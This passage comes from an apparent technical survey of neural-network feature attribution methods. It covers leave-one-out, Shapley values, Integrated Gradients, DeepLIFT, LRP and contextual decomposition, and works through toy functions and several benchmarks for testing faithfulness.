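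This problem is more serious for some models and features than for others. A prompt with half of its documents missing is still an ordinary prompt, and a vision transformer can drop patches without replacing them. Deleting half of the sentences is riskier because it can change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John instead.

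Conditional replacement avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can credit features that the model ignores. In the café example, each of the two thermometer readings gets a Shapley value of 40, half of the rise of 80, although the model never uses the Fahrenheit reading. Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers welcome this behaviour because it can reveal that a model's input is a proxy for a protected characteristic, while others consider it a paradox.

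Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. The paper shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of inputs.

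The expression "1 OR 0" shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. The only irreducible rule is that the answer is 1 if the first value is 1, so the second value is irrelevant. If hidden values are equally likely to be 0 or 1, revealing the second value while the first is hidden lowers the expected answer from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. Revealing it when the first is already known changes nothing. The second feature's Shapley value is the average of −1/4 and 0, or −1/8.

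This score is correct as a contribution to the expected answer, because learning the second value first does lower the expectation, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what guarantees the answer. Leave-one-out always gives zero to a feature that is irrelevant in this sense, because the remaining features still guarantee the output. But it also gives zero to both values in "1 OR 1", where each one guarantees the output by itself.

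## Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and other decompositions of the output

Shapley values divide the whole output among the features, but estimating them usually takes many more forward passes than leave-one-out. Another group of methods divides the output using the network's weights, activations and gradients, and often needs far fewer passes. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, DeepLIFT, objected that perturbation needs a separate forward pass for each removal and can underrate features when the output is saturated, as min(1, x1 + x2) is when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.

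Whether leave-one-out is too slow depends on the number of features. A prompt with ten documents needs only 11 forward passes, fewer than some of the faster methods below need. The complaint about saturation is fair if the scores are meant to divide credit among the features, but not if they are meant to measure whether each feature is necessary. The alternatives also need access to the model's internals.

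### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of min(1, x1 + x2) is zero at the input (1, 1), where the output is flat, but it isn't zero all the way from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies this average by the distance that the feature travels:

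score of feature i = (xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ gi(α) dα

Here bi is the feature's baseline value, and gi(α) is the gradient for feature i when every feature is a fraction α of the way from its baseline to its actual value. The leave-one-out score is the same integral, except that only feature i moves and the others stay at their actual values.

Both inputs equal α at each point on the line. For min(1, x1 + x2), the sum is 2α, which reaches the cap of 1 halfway along. The gradient for x1 is therefore 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, which averages to 1/2. For x1 × x2, the gradient for x1 is x2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 1/2. Each input scores 1/2 for both functions.

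Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, because the slopes along the line add up to the total change in the output. For both toy functions, completeness and equal treatment of the two inputs mean that the only possible score for each input is 1/2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same scores as the Shapley value, and these scores don't distinguish the two functions.

In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The analyst can use completeness to check whether there are enough points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the scores for x1 × x2 are 0.6 each and sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so the analyst needs more. With 100 points the sum is 1.01.

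The method has helped find mistakes in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because a flaw in the architecture kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the name "Charles" made the network favour the yes-or-no type.

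### The path and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that give the same output on every input. The gradient fails sensitivity because it can be zero where the output has saturated.

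Leave-one-out satisfies both axioms. If only one feature differs from the baseline, removing it produces the baseline, so its score is the whole difference in output. The score also depends only on the network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. Unlike leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness.

But completeness doesn't determine the scores, because every path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the right total. For min(1, x1 + x2), if x1 moves to 1 before x2 moves, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, and the reverse order swaps the scores. Leave-one-out gives each feature the score it would get on a path where it moves last. No path has every feature moving last, so leave-one-out scores needn't add up to the right total. Shapley values average each feature's score over all the paths that move one feature at a time.

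Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it, but its scores can still be odd. Suppose a workshop has three table tops and one set of legs, so it can make min(3, 1) = 1 table. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), sets of legs are always scarcer than tops, so only the legs have a nonzero gradient. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the legs 1 and the tops 0. Leave-one-out gives each 1, because the workshop can't make a table without both, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

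Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and say the choice between their answer and the Shapley value seems somewhat subjective. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit, but a score of zero is misleading for someone who wants to know what would happen without the tops.

The scores depend on the baseline too. If the bank's baseline for savings is zero, the applicant with $6,000 gets 12 points for savings. If the baseline is $5,000, which is past the limit, the applicant gets none. Leave-one-out gives the same two answers, so it has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal. Without the second condition, the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

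*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline for photographs and a vector of zeros for each word, but the best choice isn't always obvious. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, compared several methods on restaurant and film reviews. They got reasonable scores from Integrated Gradients only after long experimentation and advice from its developers. They settled on a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores for each review. Even then, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of one dataset.

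Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on unusual inputs. Its straight-line path includes very dark versions of the photograph and, for text, vectors that correspond to no word, though it avoids the patchwork images that Shapley values require.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a ratio of two finite changes. The analyst chooses a reference input as the baseline and runs the network on both it and the actual input. Each unit then has two values, and DeepLIFT explains the difference between them.

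The next table shows these differences for the saturated network described earlier, which computes min(1, x1 + x2) by subtracting its one hidden unit from 1.

| Quantity | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Hidden unit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For each step, DeepLIFT calculates a multiplier, which is the contribution to the later quantity divided by the change in the earlier one. In a linear step the multiplier is the weight, so it is −1 from x1 to the sum and −1 from the hidden unit to the output. The Rescale rule handles the nonlinear step between them by dividing the change in the hidden unit by the change in the sum, which gives −1/−2 = 1/2. The gradient of this step is zero at the input, so an ordinary gradient calculation gives zero for x1.

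Multipliers combine along a chain as gradients do. For x1, the product is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2, and x1 changed by 1, so its score is 1/2. The same holds for x2. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the number of features.

The Rescale rule gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients for the workshop. One way to compute min(x1, x2) is x1 − h, where the hidden unit h is x1 − x2 with negative results set to zero. With 3 tops and 1 set of legs, h is 2, to which the tops contribute 3 and the legs contribute −1. Since h is subtracted from x1, the tops' total attribution is 3 − 3 = 0 and the legs' is −(−1) = 1.

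Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the legs could lower h only because the tops had raised it. They added the RevealCancel rule, which separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit and averages the effect of each over the two possible orders of adding them.

- The tops' contribution of +3 raises h from 0 to 3 if it arrives first. If it arrives second, the sum goes from −1 to 2 and h rises from 0 to 2. The average is 2.5.
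- The legs' contribution of −1 leaves h at 0 if it arrives first and lowers it from 3 to 2 if it arrives second. The average is −0.5.

The tops now get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the legs get 0.5. RevealCancel computes Shapley values inside each unit with only two players, the positive total and the negative total, so it stays fast however many inputs the unit has.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences into which they had inserted binding sites for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks, similar to computing x1 × x2, was to recognise sequences that contained both kinds of site. Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave the TAL1 sites no positive credit for this task. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. When a sequence contained several TAL1 sites, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel spread the credit among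 them.

RevealCancel can give credit to inputs that are only noise and cancel each other out, and in the DNA network the scores were cleaner when the convolutional layers used Rescale instead. The analyst therefore has to choose a rule for each layer as well as a reference.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the output itself backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its sum. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its inputs contributed 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any that goes to the biases.

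In a linear model, this gives the leave-one-out scores. In a network with saturation, the constants can receive all of the relevance. For example, in the network for min(1, x1 + x2), the output at (1, 1) is the constant 1 minus a hidden unit of 0, so both inputs get zero. This fits an earlier result, cited by Shrikumar and colleagues, that the original rules amount to multiplying each input by its gradient, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability.

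A network can also compute "both inputs are needed" without multiplication. It adds x1 and x2, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. At (1, 1), the sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so each input gets 1 and the constant gets −1. The next table compares the methods on this network, the capped sum and the workshop, with a baseline of zero.

| Method | Either is enough, at (1, 1) | Both are needed, at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2), at (3, 1) |
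|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The basic rule was not enough for transformers, the design behind current language models. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys to score each pair of tokens, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and multiplies the weights by the values. The older rules don't properly cover softmax or the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the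 values.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for these steps too. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. For softmax, it uses a linear approximation with a constant term that absorbs part of the relevance, because softmax produces weights of 1/N for N tokens even when all its inputs are zero. The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass.

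It also scores units inside the network, whereas perturbation would need separate removals at each layer to do so. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find units that affected how a language model completed "Ice bears live in the". They changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off one unit and activating others.

Researchers are still using and revising these rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) scores tokens with rules from AttnLRP, and *RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds attribution for token positions. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE, a recent method for vision transformers, again holds the attention weights fixed, so researchers have not settled on one way to treat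 attention.

### The same function with different scores

An attribution method that follows a network's internal steps can give the same inputs different scores in two networks that always have the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AttnLRP with the function x1 × x2 × x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product of x1 and x2, which is then split into 6 for each. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The leave-one-out score of every input is 24 in both networks.

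DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues describe such a pair, in which one network subtracts 1 from x1 before a nonlinear step and the other subtracts it afterwards. For the input (3, 1), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

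Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. Finding out which of two copies of a fact a model used requires a method that depends on the model's internal steps, so implementation invariance would be a drawback. But the order in which a network multiplies three numbers is not informative in this way, and scores that change with that order reflect the propagation rule more than the model.

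You et al. also measured how well these methods approximate leave-one-out scores in BERT. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the average correlation was 0.52 for the version of relevance propagation that holds attention weights fixed, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two versions of relevance propagation had correlations of 0.25 and 0.26, and Integrated Gradients had 0.00. These figures measure agreement with leave-one-out, not accuracy, and a method that divides credit among redundant words should produce different scores. But they show that none of the three is a reliable substitute for leave-one-out, at least in this model.

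Rules written for a network's operations also need revision whenever those operations change. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of relevance propagation for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main component of each layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove the dependence on architecture by applying rules to the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. Researchers then don't have to write rules for each new design, but the scores still depend on which operations the network uses.

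### Contextual decomposition

The methods above score single features and, for a phrase, add up the scores of its words. Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition to score phrases directly in an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. At each word, gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, multiply parts of the state and so control how much of it the network keeps, adds and passes on.

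The analyst picks a phrase, and the method splits every number in the state into a part that comes only from the phrase and a part that involves anything else. Gates complicate this because they multiply two quantities that may each contain both parts. If the quantities are p + r and q + s, where p and q come only from the phrase, the product is pq + ps + rq + rs. The method assigns pq to the phrase and the other three terms to the rest. For a nonlinear function of a sum, it averages each term's effect over the orders in which the terms could be added, which is again a small Shapley calculation. The phrase's score comes from its part of the final state.

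For x1 × x2, the method gives 0 to each input alone and 1 to the two together. It therefore measures something closer to sufficiency than to necessity, and the pair's score minus the sum of its members' scores shows the interaction. This works only for interactions that come from multiplication. If we treat the hidden unit in the network for min(1, x1 + x2) in the same way, each input gets 1/2 and the pair gets 1. No interaction appears, although the true interaction term is −1, because averaging over orders has already divided it between the inputs.

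Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase that contains the strongly positive word "favorite". Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the other methods they compared gave "favorite" a negative or neutral score. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

This is useful for understanding how the network combines the two halves, but it doesn't make the leave-one-out score wrong. In that sentence, "favorite" is part of a complaint, and the leave-one-out score correctly shows that the word did not make the review look more positive. The contextual score instead measures the sentiment the network assigns to "my favorite" by itself.

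### Comparing the scores with logistic regression

To compare the methods on single words, Murdoch and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same reviews. This model gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. They then measured how closely each method's scores for the LSTM correlated with these weights. They say researchers generally treat such weights as a "gold standard" for interpretability if the logistic regression is accurate enough.

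| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Leave-one-out does poorly here, but the comparison favours scores that ignore context. A method that did not use the LSTM at all and returned the regression weights would have a correlation of 1. On SST, the LSTM had an accuracy of 87.2% and the regression 83.2%, and much of that difference presumably comes from phrases such as "used to be my favorite", where a word's effect differs from its usual one. Accurate scores for the LSTM should differ from the regression weights in these cases, which lowers their correlation.

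Murdoch and colleagues also used SST's human labels for individual phrases. They looked for reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole, such as praise for an actress followed by a complaint about her choice of films. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Cell decomposition, which had the highest correlation on Yelp, scored 0.

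This is better evidence because it uses phrases in context and doesn't rely on a simpler model. But the labels still describe a phrase's meaning to a person rather than its effect on the network's output, so the test favours a method that scores phrases by themselves. The test supports using contextual decomposition to see how an LSTM processes the parts of a sentence, but it provides little evidence about which method best identifies the words that the prediction depended on.

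*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to transformers. It splits each query, key and value into a relevant part and a remainder. The relevant part of an attention score comes only from the relevant parts of the query and key, and all other terms go into the remainder.

They applied the method to a model's components instead of its input, to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. On three tasks for which other researchers had identified circuits by hand, the method recovered them with an average score of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, compared with hours for an earlier method that removes connections one at a time. The method still requires choosing a baseline,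 since the relevant part of a component is often its difference from its average value over some dataset.

### What a complete and linear method can't tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can show how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the bank's score, or a hospital whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

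The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the output rises from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 10 at the feature's actual value of 5. Completeness then requires a score of 10. One model's output might rise steadily by 2 per unit. Another's might rise by 3 per unit to 12 at a value of 4, then fall by 2 per unit. A small increase in the feature from its actual value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but the score is 10 for both.

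Leave-one-out also gives 10 for both models, although it isn't complete in general. The theorem is therefore not a reason to return to leave-one-out for questions about small changes.

To state the result, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a test with two possible answers. The user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the actual input. Specificity is the chance of correctly rejecting a behaviour that the model doesn't have, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting one that it does have, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

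specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, so in the worst case the attribution adds nothing. The theorem has several conditions.

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, or at least take more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
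- The user knows nothing else about the model, and the guarantee has to hold for every model that is possible.

The last condition is the easiest to dispute, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. So Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution could predict either the direction of the output's change or whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

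Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image test was hard for any method because the features were single pixels, which have little effect on most networks.

Despite the theorem, all of these methods are correct in a linear model, and the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Making a change and running the model again also shows its effect directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in ten features can alter the output by more than 1%. This test never gives a false positive.

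The theorem also doesn't cover the question leave-one-out was designed to answer, which is how much the output changes when a feature is removed. Deleting a document moves a feature all the way to its baseline, and a document that is either present or absent can't change by a small amount. One extra forward pass without the document gives the exact effect of deleting it.

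## Tests of faithfulness

A leave-one-out score measures exactly the effect of removing one feature while all the others stay. Researchers who test the method's faithfulness want to know whether the score is also a good guide to something broader, such as which features the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

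An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge sees a heatmap that highlights past convictions. If the model relied on the defendant's postcode instead, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, because the judge will act on it.

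Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human opinion to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users aren't good evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. By this standard, Liu and colleagues were testing plausibility rather than faithfulness when they compared attributions with sentences that people had marked as important.

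### Faithful to what?

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness that researchers could test directly. Most tests instead rely on an assumption about how models reason. A common one is that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Leave-one-out passes any test based on this assumption because its scores depend only on outputs. But two models with the same outputs may use different copies of a repeated fact, and leave-one-out gives both models the same scores.

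Tests of heatmaps usually assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Both toy functions violate this assumption, so one score per feature cannot describe them completely. Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Leave-one-out as the yardstick

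Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers often judge one method by comparing it with another. Murdoch and colleagues tested leave-one-out against the weights of a logistic regression, while You and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues in AttriBoT, treated it as the target that other methods should match.

Attention weights set how much each word's internal vector counts in a network's summary of a text, and many researchers had read them as explanations. To test this reading, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with leave-one-out scores in recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions and compared sentences. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. Leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better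 with gradients than with attention weights.

A low correlation could also result from a flaw in leave-one-out, because two words that can replace each other may both score near zero even if the network uses both. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither leave-one-out nor the gradient is "ground truth". They had separate evidence against attention as an explanation, since very different attention weights often produced nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply that criticises their experiments, still calls leave-one-out and gradient scores "well-grounded".

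Many comparisons of attribution methods are circular because they treat one method's scores as correct. When an input repeats a fact, leave-one-out gives the copies no credit, while methods such as Shapley values divide the credit among them. A researcher who treats either approach as correct will therefore mark down the other.

### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Ancona and colleagues avoided this circle by checking predictions against the model. A method satisfies what they call Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, the scores sum to the change in output from removing the whole group. When n = 1, this is the definition of leave-one-out, so any other method that satisfies it must give the same scores as leave-one-out. When n is the total number of features, it is completeness.

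| Function and removal | Actual fall in output | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley or Integrated Gradients prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2), one input | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| min(1, x1 + x2), both inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 × x2, one input | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 × x2, both inputs | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No pair of scores could match every row for either function. Sensitivity-1 fixes each score at its leave-one-out value, and Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to sum to the change in output from removing both features, which they don't. With 20 features, 20 scores would have to predict the effects of removing over a million different groups.

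This reasoning underlies the proof that the methods Ancona and colleagues compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only when the model behaves linearly. Leave-one-out alone requires only that the inputs don't interact. For example, its scores for x1² + x2² add up correctly even though the function isn't linear. The theorem requires full linearity because it also covers the gradient multiplied by the input, which can give the wrong effect for removing even a single feature.

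No method passes completely on a typical network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came to passing. They took about a thousand inputs from each dataset and drew 100 random groups of n features from each input. They removed one group at a time and calculated the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the changes in output, varying n from 1 to about 80% of the features.

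Occlusion necessarily had a perfect correlation at n = 1. The correlation fell as n increased, but on simple networks it remained fairly high even for medium-sized groups of features. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for effects that involve many features. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, these gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a contribution wrong.

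The handwritten zero on which Integrated Gradients overtook occlusion after about 20 pixels fits this pattern. Unlike occlusion, Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty centre of the digit. Ancona and colleagues suggest that changing one pixel there has little effect, but changing several together has a larger one. A person might prefer the Integrated Gradients map regardless of the test result, because an empty centre is a sensible clue to a zero, but that would be a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

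Random groups are a weak test for redundancy. If five of 100 features are copies of the same evidence, a random group of 50 contains all five only about 3% of the time. The correlation also does not depend on scale, so scores that are all twice as large as they should be get the same result as correct ones.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model for which they already know part of the correct explanation. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this by planting trojans, hidden rules that link a particular trigger to a wrong answer. They pasted small pictures into a few ImageNet photographs, changed those photographs' labels, and continued training a ResNet-50 on the dataset. The pasted pictures were 64 by 64 pixels and covered about 8% of the image. After this training, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere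 in a photograph made the network classify the photograph as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time.

Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers, using two networks, and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's position. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which highlights outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently outperformed the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and sampled Shapley values, slightly outperformed it on average. When the team instead measured the average distance between each map and the correct one, most methods did worse than a blank map, and only occlusion consistently did better.

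This is good evidence that occlusion can find a single decisive region, but the test suits it unusually well. Each image contains only one trigger, and nothing else in the photograph is likely to make the network output "bullfrog". Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion performs poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. The sliding patch may also explain part of the result, because feature ablation, which removes parts of the input one at a time without a sliding patch, only modestly beat the edge detector.

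*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces DiFull, a test in which some parts of the image cannot affect the output. The test arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid but passes each one separately through the network's convolutional layers and then to its own classifier. The classifier's output for the top-left photograph therefore depends only on that photograph. DiFull scores an attribution method by the share of its positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a uniform map scores 1/4.

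Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the model's output. Its small errors came from patches that overlapped two photographs. Gradient methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM often failed when the bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, because it highlighted both. RISE was inconsistent because its random masks can hide disconnected regions together with relevant ones, so some disconnected regions get credit by chance.

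DiFull can show that an attribution is impossible, but not that it is correct. Random noise confined to the correct photograph would score perfectly. The gradient methods illustrate this weakness. In an ordinary grid, where all four photographs pass through the network together, their positive pixel-level scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. The ordinary grid is also flawed, because the network may really use a dog in one corner as evidence for a different breed in another.

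### Deletion curves

Most comparisons of attribution methods use deletion curves, which don't require knowing in advance which features matter. The analyst removes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plots the model's output. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

Adding a minor third input to the first toy function shows which rankings score well on this measure. The function becomes min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1 × x3, with all three inputs equal to 1. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.1, so x3 ranks first. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so x3 ranks last.

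| Features removed | Output, leave-one-out order | Output, Shapley order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.78** | **0.58** |

Leave-one-out identifies the better feature to remove first, but its deletion curve is worse overall. The area under the curve and the Shapley formula both give equal weight to every number of removed features. A deletion curve is therefore a reasonable test of how well a ranking works for removing many features, but it favours methods whose scores are already based on such removals.

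The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) repeated one comparison in 40 ways, combining five replacements, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most influential features first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least influential first produced 23. A researcher could make almost any method look best by choosing the setup. In one example with three methods, Integrated Gradients came first when pixels from other training images filled the gaps and last when a generative model filled them.

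Blücher and colleagues recommend measuring the area between the curves for the two orders of removal. A replacement that disrupts the network's predictions lowers both curves, so part of its effect cancels. With this measure, the 40 setups produced only seven rankings of the methods, which differed only among low-ranked methods. They then compared more methods on a ResNet-50, dividing each image into 25 segments. A random ranking of the segments scores 0 and the best possible score is 1.

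| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.33 |
| Restoring one segment alone | 0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

The methods that remove or restore segments had an advantage because they filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, just as the test did. Shapley values still scored 0.40 when they used the average colour instead. Leave-one-out did better than Integrated Gradients here, although the measure rewards removing many segments. In the three-input example above, the gap between the average outputs is 0.2 for Shapley values and −0.2 for leave-one-out, which is worse than a random order. Leave-one-out's clearly positive score on photographs suggests that such severe redundancy isn't typical when segments are large.

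### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that deletion curves mix the effect of losing information with the effect of showing the network strange images. They replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the object was still there.

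Their alternative is called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR.

1. Calculate an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better attribution.

On this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, which at 196 patches per image would have needed about 250 million forward passes for ImageNet's training images alone.

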